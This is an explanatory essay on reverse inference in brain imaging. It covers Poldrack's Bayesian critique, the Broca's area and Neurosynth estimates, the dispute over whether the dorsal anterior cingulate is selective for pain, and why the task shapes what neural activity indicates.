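# Reverse inference: reading mental content from neural activity, and why it requires knowing the task

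## What a reverse inference is

Reverse inference means concluding from neural activity that a particular mental process was under way, or that a person had a particular thing in mind. The name comes from brain imaging, where researchers make this inference whenever they explain a region's activity by a mental process that other studies have linked to that region. Most of the debate concerns functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood.

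*You Love Your iPhone. Literally* (Lindstrom, 2011), an opinion piece in the New York Times, contains a simple example of reverse inference. Martin Lindstrom, a branding consultant, wanted to know whether people are addicted to their iPhones. He and a neuromarketing firm used fMRI to study eight men and eight women aged 18 to 25 as they were exposed to the sound and, separately, video of a ringing and vibrating iPhone. He was most struck by a "flurry of activation" in the insular cortex, or insula, a fold of tissue deep in each side of the brain, which he linked to feelings of love and compassion. He concluded that the subjects loved their phones and did not show the classic brain signs of addiction.

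Within days the Times printed a reply from Russell Poldrack, a neuroscientist then at the University of Texas at Austin, and 44 other neuroscientists. The newspaper shortened the letter, but Poldrack posted the full text as *NYT Letter to the Editor* (2011). The signers pointed out that the insula is active in as many as one third of brain imaging studies, and that in studies of decision making it is associated with negative emotions more often than positive ones. (In later lecture slides, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, Poldrack gave a lower but still high figure of up to 20% of studies for some points in the insula.) Love is therefore only one of several possible explanations for insula activity. A parodist in the magazine Discover made the same point by reversing the inference, arguing that because seeing an iPhone also activates the insula, people who hear their partner's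 voice must be responding as they would to a top-of-the-range smartphone.

### What the instruments measure

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses. The most direct way to observe one neuron is to place a fine electrode beside it and count its pulses, which researchers call single-cell firing. They do this mostly in animals.

fMRI is far less direct. When neurons release neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals from cell to cell, blood flow and oxygenation rise in the surrounding tissue, as Poldrack and Wagner explain in *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* (2004). The scanner detects the change in oxygenation and gives one value for each small block of tissue, called a voxel. A voxel contains many thousands of neurons, and the blood takes seconds to respond to pulses that last about a millisecond. Two groups of cells with quite different roles can therefore sit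 in one voxel and produce the same reading.

The raw reading also means little by itself, so imaging researchers work by subtraction. They record a target condition, which includes the process of interest, and a control condition, which is a related task or a resting baseline, and look for local differences in oxygen supply between the two. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* (2022) summarizes this logic. A brain activation is a measured rise in signal in one condition compared with another. To look for activity tied to word meaning, for example, an experimenter can record people while they judge whether words name living things and while they count syllables, then subtract the second recording from the first.

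"The insula was active" therefore always means "the insula was more active than in some other condition", and the other condition matters a great deal. Lindstrom did not name one in his article. If he compared a ringing phone with silence, the difference could reflect surprise, attention, an urge to answer, or anything else that distinguishes hearing a phone from hearing nothing. He also wrote that his subjects' brains responded as they would to a girlfriend, boyfriend or family member, but he reported no scans of the same people with someone they loved.

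### Process and content, forward and reverse

A mental process is a kind of operation, such as remembering or feeling pain. Mental content is what a mental state is about, such as the particular face someone remembers. The two vary independently, because a person can remember different faces and can also remember, imagine or fear the same face.

In Lindstrom's claim, love is the process (loosely speaking) and the iPhone is the content. The insula result bears at most on the process, since nothing in a rise of blood oxygen there indicated a phone. Lindstrom knew the response concerned a phone because he had presented one, so the content came from his knowledge of the task. Elsewhere in the article, he did try to read content from a region. The auditory cortex was active during the video, and he took this to mean that the subjects' brains "heard" the phone as well as seeing it, which he called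 synesthesia. A more ordinary explanation would be that the subjects were listening for a sound that never came, or recalling a ringtone.

Laboratories usually reason in the other direction first. In a forward inference, researchers start from a task that they take to engage a certain process and conclude that the process produces the activity they observe. Poldrack (2008), in *The role of fMRI in Cognitive Neuroscience*, describes the standard procedure: compare conditions that differ in whether they engage the process, and infer that the regions which differ take part in it. (The psychologist Richard Henson uses the term more narrowly. For Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, a forward inference uses different patterns of activity to decide between rival theories of how a task is done, and it need not matter which regions are involved. The broader sense is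 the one that contrasts with reverse inference, and it is the sense in use here.)

Forward inference has weaknesses too. It is correlational, so it cannot show that a region is necessary for the process. Poldrack's example is the hippocampus, which is active during a simple form of conditioning that people with hippocampal damage learn normally. Forward inference also relies on the experimenter's account of the task, but tasks differ in more ways than the experimenter has in mind. Poldrack and Wagner note that a task designed to engage the sounds of words may also engage their meanings.

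Even a perfect forward inference does not justify the reverse inference. If pain reliably activates the insula, a researcher can predict insula activity in the scan of someone in pain. But to infer pain from insula activity, the researcher also needs to know what else activates the insula.

### The three-step argument

Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, complained of an "epidemic" of reverse inference in the discussion sections of fMRI papers, his own included. He reduced the reasoning to three steps, which run roughly as follows:

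1. In this study, area Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when process X was (supposedly) engaged.
3. So the activity in area Z shows that task A engaged process X.

Logicians call this error affirming the consequent. The second step shows, at best, that if X is engaged, then Z is active. The first step shows that Z is active, and the conclusion is that X is engaged. But Z could also be active for other reasons, so both premises can be true while the conclusion is false.

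The argument becomes valid if the second step is changed to "Z is active if and only if X is engaged." The "only if" half makes it valid, because if nothing except X ever activates Z, then activity in Z guarantees X. Few researchers would make that claim about any region they study, and Poldrack and Wagner acknowledge this about the regions their own inferences rely on. The iPhone letter includes the same objection, that a region and a mental state rarely map one to one.

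Poldrack used two examples from published research whose main conclusions relied on reverse inference. Both concern the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that earlier work had linked to reward, but they differ considerably in how much other evidence supports the conclusion.

The first is an experiment on revenge. De Quervain, Fischbacher and colleagues, in *The Neural Basis of Altruistic Punishment* (2004), had pairs of strangers play a game with real money. Each player started with 10 units. Player A could send his 10 to player B, and the experimenter quadrupled the gift, which left B with 50. B could then return half or keep everything. When B kept everything, A had one minute to decide whether to punish him. During that minute, the researchers scanned A's brain with positron emission tomography (PET), which measures blood flow with a radioactive tracer. In one condition, punishment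 was free for A and took real money from B. In another, it was symbolic and B lost nothing. Among the 14 men in the analysis, punishment that took B's money produced more activity than symbolic punishment in the caudate nucleus, a part of the dorsal striatum. De Quervain and colleagues concluded that people get satisfaction from punishing those who break norms.

This has the three-step form, but the researchers also had other support for the inference. They predicted the result in advance from the hypothesis that punishing is satisfying. The two conditions differed only in whether the punishment had any effect. Among the 11 men who punished as hard as they could when it was free, those with stronger caudate activity spent more of their own money on punishing when it was costly, as one would expect if the signal reflected anticipated satisfaction.

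This evidence is not conclusive. Fourteen subjects is a small sample, and the researchers describe the dorsal striatum as a region that combines information about reward and goal-directed action. Unlike symbolic punishment, effective punishment has consequences, so some of the difference could come from planning an act that matters. Even if the process was reward, we still wouldn't know what the subjects found rewarding. Besides the satisfaction of revenge, *Beyond revenge* (2011) lists the experience of power and the expectation of future rewards as possible benefits of punishing, and caudate activity alone does not distinguish among them.

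Poldrack's other illustration is weaker. In *Pup Suckling Is More Rewarding Than Cocaine*, Ferris, Kulkarni and colleagues (2005) used fMRI to compare how mother rats' brains responded to suckling and to cocaine. Suckling activated the mothers' dopamine reward system, while cocaine suppressed it. Cocaine did activate the system in females that had never had pups. The researchers inferred from the greater activity during suckling that it was more rewarding than cocaine.

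The inference here works only if activity in the striatum indicates reward and the amount of activity measures the amount of reward, on the same scale for a drug that acts chemically on the dopamine system and for the touch of a litter. The response to cocaine also varies between animals. *Does motherhood dampen cocaine's effects?* (University of Michigan, 2012) reports that mother rats respond to the drug much differently from females that have never given birth, in both behaviour and brain chemistry. The contrast may therefore reflect motherhood's effect on the cocaine response as much as the pleasures of nursing.

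The Society for Neuroscience stretched the result further in its press release, *Maternal Nursing Instinct Found to Be More Biologically Rewarding Than Ingesting Cocaine* (2004), which said that female rats prefer nursing to cocaine "given the choice". The scans recorded a response to each, but the rats were not offered a choice between them. Mother rats will press a lever to get access to pups, and a test of that kind with both rewards on offer would have given direct evidence of preference. In *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Conscious Animals*, Ferris's group later called data interpretation the biggest problem in imaging animal emotions, because an animal cannot rate its feelings on a scale as a human volunteer can.

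### Why an invalid deduction can still be evidence

Reverse inference can still provide evidence without being deductively valid, as almost no inference in empirical science is. Poldrack compares it to inferring rain from clouds. Suppose that rain falls on 20 days in 100, that 30 days in 100 are cloudy, and that it never rains from a clear sky. "It is cloudy, so it is raining" is an invalid argument, because 10 of the 30 cloudy days stay dry. But someone who sees clouds should raise their estimate of the chance of rain from 20% to about 67%. Clouds are evidence of rain because they are more common when it rains than when it does not.

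Brain activity is evidence for a mental process in the same way, and the strength of that evidence depends on how selective the activity is for the process and how likely the process already was, given the task. A reverse inference can therefore be anything from nearly worthless to quite strong. The fallacy is to treat step 3 as settled once steps 1 and 2 are in place.

Poldrack adds that scientists want explanations of how the brain works more than they want deductive laws, and that explanations often start as abductive inferences, or guesses at what would explain an observation. On this view, a reverse inference is useful because it suggests a hypothesis that someone then tests. Poldrack and Wagner give an example from memory research. Psychologists had long argued over whether repeating words by rote, without thinking about their meaning, is enough to create a lasting memory. Many studies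 had linked the rear part of the left inferior prefrontal cortex to processing the sounds of words. Davachi, Maril and Wagner then found that activity there during rote repetition predicted how well people later remembered the individual items. The natural interpretation is that processing sounds helps to form memories. This interpretation still rests on a reverse inference, but it draws on earlier work and addresses a specific question, and further experiments could prove it wrong.

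Poldrack notes that the limits of reverse inference from brain imaging also apply to inferences from any other observable data, including behaviour. For example, a slow response may reflect conflict, caution or tiredness.

Reverse inference also applies to artificial neural networks. These networks consist of units, each of which typically multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Unlike a brain activation, which is a difference between two conditions, a network activation is the value itself, and a researcher with access to the network can read it exactly rather than infer it from blood flow. Suppose that one unit has produced high values for pictures of dogs. It now produces a high value for a new picture, and the researcher concludes that the network is representing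 a dog. This is the same three-step argument, with a unit in place of area Z. If the unit also produces high values for fur, or for the lawns on which people photograph their dogs, the conclusion can be false even though every measurement is exact. The same error can occur when researchers use a more elaborate probe or feature instead of a single unit.

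## How strongly activity supports a mental process

In Poldrack's weather example, clouds were eight times as common on rainy days as on dry ones. Researchers can use counts of published studies to estimate a similar ratio for the brain, comparing how often a region is active when a mental process is engaged and when it isn't. For language and Broca's area, perhaps the most famous pairing, the estimated ratio is a little over two.

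### From Bayes' theorem to the Bayes factor

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis in the light of new evidence. Let X mean that the process was engaged and Z that the region was active, and read the vertical bar as "given":

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) × P(X) / [P(Z | X) × P(X) + P(Z | not X) × P(not X)]

- P(X) is the prior, the probability of the process before anyone looks at the neural signal. Poldrack notes that it always depends on the task.
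- P(Z | X) is how often the region is active when the process is engaged. Forward inference studies estimate this number.
- P(Z | not X) is how often the region is active when the process is not engaged. Informal reverse inferences usually leave it out.
- P(not X) is 1 minus the prior.
- P(X | Z) is the posterior, the probability of the process once we know that the region was active.

The numerator is the probability that the process was engaged and the region was active. The denominator adds the probability that the region was active without the process. The posterior is therefore the share of all active cases in which the process was engaged.

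The contribution of the evidence is easier to see in odds, which are a probability divided by 1 minus that probability. The theorem for "not X" has the same bottom line as the theorem for X, so dividing one by the other cancels it:

P(X | Z) / P(not X | Z) = [P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X)] × [P(X) / P(not X)]

The left side of the equation is the posterior odds, and the last term on the right is the prior odds. The prior odds are multiplied by the Bayes factor, P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X). It measures the region's selectivity for the process, which is how many times more often the region is active with the process than without it. The clouds appeared on every rainy day and on 10 of the 80 dry ones, so their Bayes factor is 1 / 0.125, or 8. The prior odds of rain are 1 to 4, so the posterior odds are 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

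If a region is active 90% of the time when people feel pain and 90% of the time when they don't, the Bayes factor is 1 and the activity is no evidence of pain. A region that is active in only 10% of painful episodes, and in 1% of other episodes, has a Bayes factor of 10. Poldrack uses a convention from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, in which a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong.

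### Broca's area in numbers

Broca's area lies in the left frontal lobe, and researchers have linked it to language since the nineteenth century. To find out how well activity there indicates language, Poldrack used BrainMap, a database of published imaging results. In September 2005 it held 3,222 experimental comparisons, taken from 749 papers and coded by the kind of behaviour under study. He centred a cube 20 mm wide on a point where an earlier experiment had found activity for both the sounds and the meanings of words, and counted the comparisons that reported activity inside it.

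| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |
| Share active | 0.191 | 0.085 |

The Bayes factor is 0.191 divided by 0.085, or about 2.3, which is weak evidence on Jeffreys's scale. The scan result would raise a prior probability of 0.5 (even odds) to a posterior of 0.69 (odds of 2.3 to 1).

A prior of 0.5 is also generous. Poldrack points out that researchers mostly make reverse inferences about processes that their task did not directly manipulate, and for those the prior should be fairly low. With a prior of 0.1, the odds rise from 1:9 to about 1:4, so the posterior probability of language is only 0.20. Even a Bayes factor of 10 would raise it only to 0.53.

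The same table shows that inactivity in the region is only weak evidence against language processing. The region was inactive in 81% of the language comparisons and 92% of the others, which gives a Bayes factor of about 0.88 and lowers a prior of 0.5 to 0.47. The evidence is weak partly because BrainMap stores the coordinates that papers report, so "not active" means only that no coordinate inside the cube was published.

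Poldrack repeated the count with cubes of different widths around the same point. The posteriors in this table follow from his Bayes factors.

| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Posterior from a prior of 0.5 | Posterior from a prior of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.63 | 0.16 |

Smaller regions were more selective, presumably because a large cube includes neighbouring tissue with other functions. This weakens inferences that name whole anatomical areas. The piece of cortex that researchers often equate with Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube, which is near the weak end of the table. However, the 4 mm result may overstate how well the method works. A small cube includes fewer studies, which makes the estimate less stable, and Poldrack centred it on a location identified in a language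 experiment.

Researchers can also add behavioral evidence, such as response times. Poldrack's example is a study by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who scanned people as they considered moral dilemmas. Some dilemmas were personal, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others. Greene's group inferred from activity in several regions that personal dilemmas engaged emotion more than impersonal ones. They also found that people took longer to call a personal act appropriate than to call it inappropriate, with the opposite pattern for impersonal acts, and attributed the delay to emotional conflict. Bayes factors multiply if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the process was engaged. Two such results with Bayes factors of 2.3 each would raise a prior probability of 0.1 to 0.37, but researchers would still have to estimate how often each result occurs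 without emotion.

### What Neurosynth computes

Poldrack's count covered one process and one region. Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues presented software called Neurosynth in *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (2011). It builds the same kind of two-by-two table for hundreds of psychological terms at every voxel in the brain, working automatically from the text of published papers. Neurosynth counts a paper as a pain study if more than one in every thousand of its words is "pain". It then collects the brain coordinates in the paper's tables and treats every voxel within 10 mm of a coordinate as active. The first version drew 100,953 coordinates from 3,489 papers.

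The method is crude, but it agrees reasonably well with manual methods. Yarkoni and colleagues found that the software had extracted 84% of the coordinates in a set entered by hand. They also built a map of pain activity by hand from 66 suitable studies, and its correlation with the automated map was 0.84.

For each term, Neurosynth can produce a forward map, P(activity | term), and a reverse map, P(term | activity), and the two can look quite different. In the forward map for working memory (holding information in mind for a short time), activity was most consistent in areas such as the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior insula. The reverse map instead identified the anterior prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex. Several frontal regions were regularly active in studies of pain and emotion, yet activity in them made it *less* likely that a study concerned pain or emotion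 (a Bayes factor below 1), because they were active even more often in studies of other things.

If the reverse map for pain has a value of 0.8 at some voxel, that is the probability that a paper that reports a result there uses the word "pain" often, not the probability that a person with activity there is in pain. Neurosynth pools all the coordinates in a paper, so a study of pain and attention contributes its attention results to the map for "pain" as well. It also counts decreases in activity the same as increases.

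The value also assumes a prior of 0.5. Yarkoni and colleagues gave every term this prior because some words are far more common in the literature than others and would otherwise dominate. A prior of 0.5 means prior odds of 1, so the posterior odds on the map equal the Bayes factor, and a value of 0.8 corresponds to a Bayes factor of 4. Readers can then combine the Bayes factor with a prior of their own.

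In the blog post *Still not selective*, Neurosynth's creator, Tal Yarkoni (2015), plotted the posterior probability of pain twice from the same data, using different priors. With a prior of 50%, the values ran from around 70% to 90%. With a prior of about 3.5%, the share of studies in the database that mention pain, they never rose much above 20%. Yarkoni doesn't think 3.5% is the right prior either, because it reflects what researchers publish, and pain could be ten times as common in actual brains. But a reverse inference needs some prior, and the choice of prior usually affects the answer more than the brain activity does.

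### Is the dorsal anterior cingulate selective for pain?

Yarkoni wrote that post during a dispute about the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), a strip of cortex on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The region is active in so many experiments that researchers have credited it with many functions, including detecting conflict, controlling behaviour, noticing important events and processing pain. In *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) argued that the confusion came from relying on forward inference. They used Neurosynth, which by then covered 10,903 studies, to look for the best reverse inference.

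They compared four terms at eight points along the dACC: "pain" (410 studies), "executive" (531), "conflict" (246) and "salience" (222). For each term and point they took the Z-score, a measure of how surprising the link between term and activity would be if the two were unrelated. "Pain" passed their threshold of 3.1 at seven of the eight points, "conflict" at one, and the other two terms at none. The highest Z-score for "pain" was 11.98, close to the highest scores for "visual" in the visual cortex (13.30) and "memory" in the hippocampus (10.41). Among all the psychological terms in the database, "pain" still ranked first at six of the eight points.

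Lieberman and Eisenberger also argued that many papers report activity "in the dACC" that is really in the supplementary motor area just above it. Yarkoni (2015), in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, admitted that the 2011 Neurosynth paper had made this mistake, but added that Lieberman and Eisenberger had made it too. In an influential 2003 study of social exclusion, they had inferred from "dACC" activity that being left out shares mechanisms with physical pain. At the coordinates they reported, Neurosynth's top terms concern movement, and pain has no significant association.

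His main objection was to the Z-scores. A Z-score grows with the number of studies as well as with the strength of the association, so it measures how confident we can be that *some* association exists. Suppose, for example, that in a set of 10,000 studies, a region is active in 10% of those that do not use a given term. Term A appears in 400 studies, and the region is active in 20% of them. Term B appears in 40 studies, and the region is active in 30% of them. The Bayes factor is 2 for A and 3 for B, so activity is better evidence for B. But A has the higher Z-score, about 6.4 compared with 4.2 for B, because it appears in ten times as many studies.

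Lieberman and Eisenberger preferred Z-scores because small samples are more likely to inflate posteriors. This worry is fair, since the figure for B in the example rests on 12 studies, and a few more or fewer would change it a lot. Yarkoni's own counterexamples have the same problem. He ranked terms by posterior at several points in the dACC, and at one of them "experiencing" (86%) beat "pain" (82%). At another, the leading terms included "dysregulation", "heat" and "happy faces", which looks partly like noise. But a Z-score does not measure selectivity, so it cannot replace a noisy estimate of it. The solution is to report how uncertain the estimate is.

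Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that they had never aimed to compare effect sizes and wanted to know whether evidence had accumulated for the reverse inference. Yarkoni answered that a reverse inference is a claim about probability. A very high Z-score is compatible with a 5% chance of pain.

Using priors taken from the database, Yarkoni found that the posterior probability of pain was no higher than 10% in most of the dACC. The posteriors for working memory and reward were about as high, and the posterior for "motor" was much higher. In *Pain in the ACC?*, a reply that Yarkoni and Poldrack also signed, Wager, Atlas and colleagues classified studies by hand instead of counting words. They took one of the seven points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had called selective for pain, found 647 studies that reported activity within 8 mm of it, and labelled the first 240 from their titles and abstracts.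 Pain was the topic of 12% of these studies, while half concerned cognition and a fifth concerned social or emotional processes.

These numbers refute the idea that dACC activity shows that someone is in pain. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the region responds preferentially to pain. "Motor" has a high posterior partly because 18% of all the studies use the word, and a common topic can have the highest posterior because of its prior alone. If pain accounts for 3.5% of studies overall and 12% of those with activity at this point, then the activity multiplies the odds of pain by nearly 4. This comparison is rough because one figure comes from word counts and the other from hand labels. A factor of nearly 4 would be moderate evidence on Jeffreys's scale, and stronger than the evidence for language from activity in a cube of ordinary size in Broca's area. Yarkoni himself accepts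 that part of the dACC has a relatively strong association with pain. A Bayes factor of about 4 and a posterior of about 12% can both be right, and most of the argument is over which of them would justify calling the region "selective" for pain.

In their reply, Lieberman and Eisenberger distinguished a strong sense of "selective," in which only pain activates the dACC, from a weak sense, in which pain is a more reliable source of dACC activity than the other terms of interest. They claimed only the weak sense. Yarkoni objected that nobody uses "selective" that way, and he seems right. In the weak sense, a region can count as selective for pain just because the researcher didn't compare pain with a process that activates the region more reliably.

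Wager and colleagues also cite single-cell recordings and other experiments that found dACC neurons involved in attention, movement, foraging, emotion and the expectation of reward. They say that only a small minority of the neurons are pain-related, and they see no reason to expect one word to describe all of the region's roughly 550 million neurons.

### Evidence for one process over another

In 2014, the philosopher Edouard Machery proposed a more careful way to defend a comparative claim: a reverse inference should compare specified hypotheses without using their priors (reported in Calzavarini and Cevolani, *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*). Machery divides P(Z | X) by P(Z | Y), where Y is a particular rival process, rather than by P(Z | not X), as Poldrack does. If the region is active more often with X than with Y, its activity favours X over Y, however probable either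 was to begin with.

This removes the argument over whether the prior for pain should be 3.5% or 50%. It also removes a less visible problem with "not X", which covers everything else a brain might be doing. P(Z | not X) is an average over all those other processes, weighted by how common each one is. In a database, the weights depend on what researchers have chosen to study. If laboratories had published many more experiments on some other process that also activates Broca's area, Poldrack's Bayes factor for language would have been lower, even though brains would work the same way. When X is compared only with Y, a region with many functions can still be useful. For example, a researcher who only needs to know whether a task engages language or arithmetic can ignore that music also activates the region.

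Comparing explanations can mislead if the comparison omits a better one. Suppose a region is active 20% of the time with pain, 10% with conflict and 30% with fear. Its activity favours pain over conflict by 2 to 1, so a researcher who considers only those two will conclude that pain is the better explanation, even though fear is better still. Calzavarini and Cevolani connect this to an old objection to inferring the best available explanation, that it may be the best of a bad lot. Yarkoni raised the same problem with the dACC paper, whose main analysis compared pain with only three groups of rivals, using a database with more than 3,000 terms. The missing candidates included learning about value, control of bodily functions such as heart rate, and fear.

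Processes can also occur together. Pain draws attention and interrupts what a person is doing, so pain and conflict may not be mutually exclusive. The hypotheses would then have to be something like "pain with conflict" and "conflict without pain".

Machery's proposal therefore works well when a well-designed task, or something else besides the scan, has already narrowed the possibilities. It supports a limited conclusion, such as "this looks more like pain than conflict". It does not give a probability that the person was in pain, and it cannot support a general claim about what the dACC is for. Lieberman and Eisenberger's analysis would not quite have satisfied it anyway, because they compared Z-scores rather than the probabilities of activity.

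### The labels on the studies

All of these estimates depend on someone deciding which studies involve which mental process. Researchers call the list of processes they choose from a cognitive ontology. When Poldrack used BrainMap's list, it divided cognition into broad headings such as attention, language, memory, music, reasoning, space and time, with a few subdivisions. He considered this coarseness the most important limitation of his analysis, because current theories in psychology make much finer distinctions.

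The Broca's-area table shows how serious this problem is, because Poldrack's counts are consistent with two different accounts of the region. The region might perform one specific operation, such as putting sounds in order, and be active whenever that operation occurs and never otherwise. If 19.1% of language comparisons and 8.5% of other comparisons happened to involve that operation, activity in the region would be a poor indicator of "language" even though it indicated the operation perfectly. Alternatively, the region might simply have many functions. The table can't show which account is correct.

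Some researchers hope to raise selectivity by changing the labels for mental functions. Calzavarini and Cevolani describe proposals for more abstract labels and for more precise ones, and either approach might work. But if researchers adjust a label until it fits the activity of one region, they learn little from the fit until they test the label on studies they did not use to make it.

Neurosynth uses the words in papers instead of an official list, so its terms are as vague as those words. Yarkoni and colleagues acknowledge that it treats "pain", "nociception" and "noxious" as separate terms although their meanings overlap closely, and that it cannot easily distinguish physical pain from emotional pain. This reliance on papers' words affected both sides of the cingulate dispute. "Salience" has several meanings, as Wager and colleagues note, so a weak result for the word is little evidence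 about the process. Lieberman and Eisenberger later suggested that the dACC tracks goals that matter for survival. They had to support this idea with forward inference from a handful of studies because "hunger", "thirst" and "breathlessness" were not among Neurosynth's terms.

The current tools have more data and, for the most part, the same kind of labels. According to *Multi-modal brain data exploration software for imaging transcriptomics*, a comparison of such programs, Neurosynth is now also part of the Python package NiMARE, and its online decoder lets users upload a brain map and find the terms that go with it. *Resolving inter-regional communication capacity in the human connectome* used Neurosynth maps that draw on more than 15,000 studies, and kept only the 123 terms that also appear in the Cognitive Atlas, a public catalogue of mental concepts. That filter removes words that don't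 name anything psychological, but it doesn't check whether a paper that uses the word "attention" measured attention. Calzavarini and Cevolani also mention that the Neurosynth website now calls its reverse inference maps "association tests".

In 2011, Yarkoni and colleagues tested Neurosynth on 281 brain maps from individual people who had done a working memory task, looked at emotional photographs or felt painful heat. It had to choose among these three conditions, and it correctly identified 94% of the working memory maps, 70% of the emotion maps and 65% of the pain maps, compared with 33% for guessing. This is a good result for a program with no training on those people, but it is comparative in Machery's sense, since the right answer was always among the three options. When the researchers had it sort studies by pairs of terms from a list of 25, it was right 72% of the time on average,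 but it could not distinguish "executive" from "working memory".

In *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (2018), Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues chose their labels more carefully. They collected the original scans from 30 studies, with 837 subjects and 196 experimental conditions, and described each condition with terms from an explicit ontology. They then trained a decoder to predict these terms from brain activity and tested it on held-out studies, three at a time. The decoder could identify terms in tasks it had not seen, so it was not only recognizing quirks of particular experiments. But nearly all of the terms describe what the experimenters presented or asked for, such as faces, digits, a right-hand response or calculation. The studies had so little higher-level cognition in common that the researchers added only one label of that kind, "language".

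## How the task changes what activity means

A prior of 3.5% for pain describes a database of studies. For a particular person in a scanner, the right prior depends on the task, meaning what the person is doing and trying to achieve, including the stimuli, instructions and responses. The prior for pain is high if the experimenter is heating the person's arm and low if the person is reading words. Poldrack noted in 2006 that the prior in his equation should be P(X | T), the probability of process X given task T, and that he had left out T for simplicity.

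In the diagram that goes with his equation, arrows run from each task to the mental processes it may engage, and from those processes to brain activity and behaviour. No arrow runs directly from the task to the activity. This suggests that the task matters only through the prior, and that activity in a region is equally strong evidence in every experiment. But the task also affects the two likelihoods, which are the probabilities of activity with the process and without it. With the task written in everywhere, the equation is:

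P(X | Z, T) = P(Z | X, T) × P(X | T) / [P(Z | X, T) × P(X | T) + P(Z | not X, T) × P(not X | T)]

P(Z | not X, T), the probability of seeing the activity without the process of interest, varies because the task determines which other processes are likely. Suppose a region responds to both language and music. It will often be active without language when people listen to melodies, but rarely when they add numbers. In Poldrack's diagram, too, more than one process can lead to the same activity.

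The probability of seeing the activity when the process occurs, P(Z | X, T), also varies with the task. Tasks may differ in how strongly they engage the process, and the control condition matters too. If people think about the meanings of words even while they count syllables, subtracting a syllable-counting condition removes some of the meaning-related activity. The region can then look inactive even though the process occurred.

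### A calculation with two tasks

Take an invented example. A researcher records 100 trials of each of two tasks and somehow knows on which trials the process occurred.

| | Task A | Task B | Both tasks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with the process | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Region active on those trials | 42 (70%) | 4 (40%) | 46 (66%) |
| Trials without the process | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Region active on those trials | 8 (20%) | 27 (30%) | 35 (27%) |
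| Bayes factor | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Probability of the process, given activity | 42/50 = 0.84 | 4/31 = 0.13 | 46/81 = 0.57 |

Activity raises the probability of the process from 0.60 to 0.84 in task A, but only from 0.10 to 0.13 in task B. The pooled figure of 0.57 is far too low for task A and more than four times the correct value for task B.

Correcting the prior for each task isn't enough if the researcher keeps the pooled Bayes factor. The posterior probabilities are then 0.79 for A and 0.21 for B. The value for B is still well above 0.13 because activity in task B is weaker evidence than the pooled Bayes factor implies. A researcher who combines a Neurosynth Bayes factor with their own prior runs the same risk, because that Bayes factor averages over thousands of studies with different tasks.

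Pooling can even create a link that exists in neither task. Suppose a second region responds to button presses, which are more common in task A. It is active on 60% of trials in A and 20% of trials in B, whether or not the process occurs, so its Bayes factor is 1 in each task. Because the process is also more common in A, the region is active in the pooled data on 54% of trials with the process and 32% of trials without it. That gives a Bayes factor of 1.7, as high as the one Poldrack found for language in his largest cube around Broca's area.

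### Estimates from the same task

One remedy is to count only studies that used the same task. Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, proposed such an estimate, which he called task-specific functional specificity. The researcher gathers earlier imaging results for one task and estimates how strongly activity in the region indicates the process within that task. In the invented example, this means using the first column for task A and the second for task B.

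Hutzler's paper appeared online well before it appeared in print, and Poldrack (2013) replied in a blog post, *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* He accepted the analysis, adding that he and Wagner had made the same point about the left prefrontal cortex in 2004, but he objected to Hutzler's framing. He wrote that researchers rarely have earlier data from very similar tasks, and that they almost always use reverse inference in areas where they don't know what to expect. He thought Hutzler had shown that reverse inference succeeds in a very limited domain, and that the title overstated this result.

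So the two agree on the mathematics, and Poldrack is surely right about a case like the iPhone study. Estimating selectivity within Lindstrom's task would require scans of many earlier volunteers watching a ringing phone, and an independent test of which of them felt love. Anyone who had such a test could have given it to Lindstrom's 16 subjects instead of inferring love from their brain activity.

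Hutzler's approach is more promising where a field has used one task for years, such as deciding whether a string of letters is a word. Even there, a stricter match makes the estimate more relevant to the task but less certain, because there are fewer studies to count.

### Functions that depend on context

Two experiments are never identical, so someone has to decide when their tasks are similar enough. The philosopher Colin Klein addresses this problem in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*, where he argues that researchers should state a region's function relative to a context.

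His main example is a patch of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, which is more active when people look at words than when they look at checkerboards. One group of researchers concluded that its function was to identify the visual forms of words. But the patch is also active when people name pictures or patches of colour, and when they read braille. Cathy Price and Karl Friston suggested a more abstract label, "sensorimotor integration", that would cover all these cases. Activity in the patch would then always indicate the same function.

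Klein accepts that the label is true but thinks it is nearly useless, because most of the cortex integrates sensation and movement in some sense. The label doesn't explain why reading activates this patch in particular, and it is hard to think of a theory of reading that it would rule out. He compares the patch to a piston in a diesel truck. Usually the piston helps drive the truck, but when the driver uses the engine brake, it compresses air and slows the truck down. Its effect depends on the valve timing and the ignition system, which are outside the piston. A description general enough to cover both effects, such as "it speeds the truck up or slows it down", also applies to everything else under the hood.

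Klein would keep the specific functions and attach a context to each. A reverse inference then runs as follows:

1. The function of region R in context C is F.
2. R is active in context C′.
3. C′ is an instance of C.
4. So the function of R in C′ is F.

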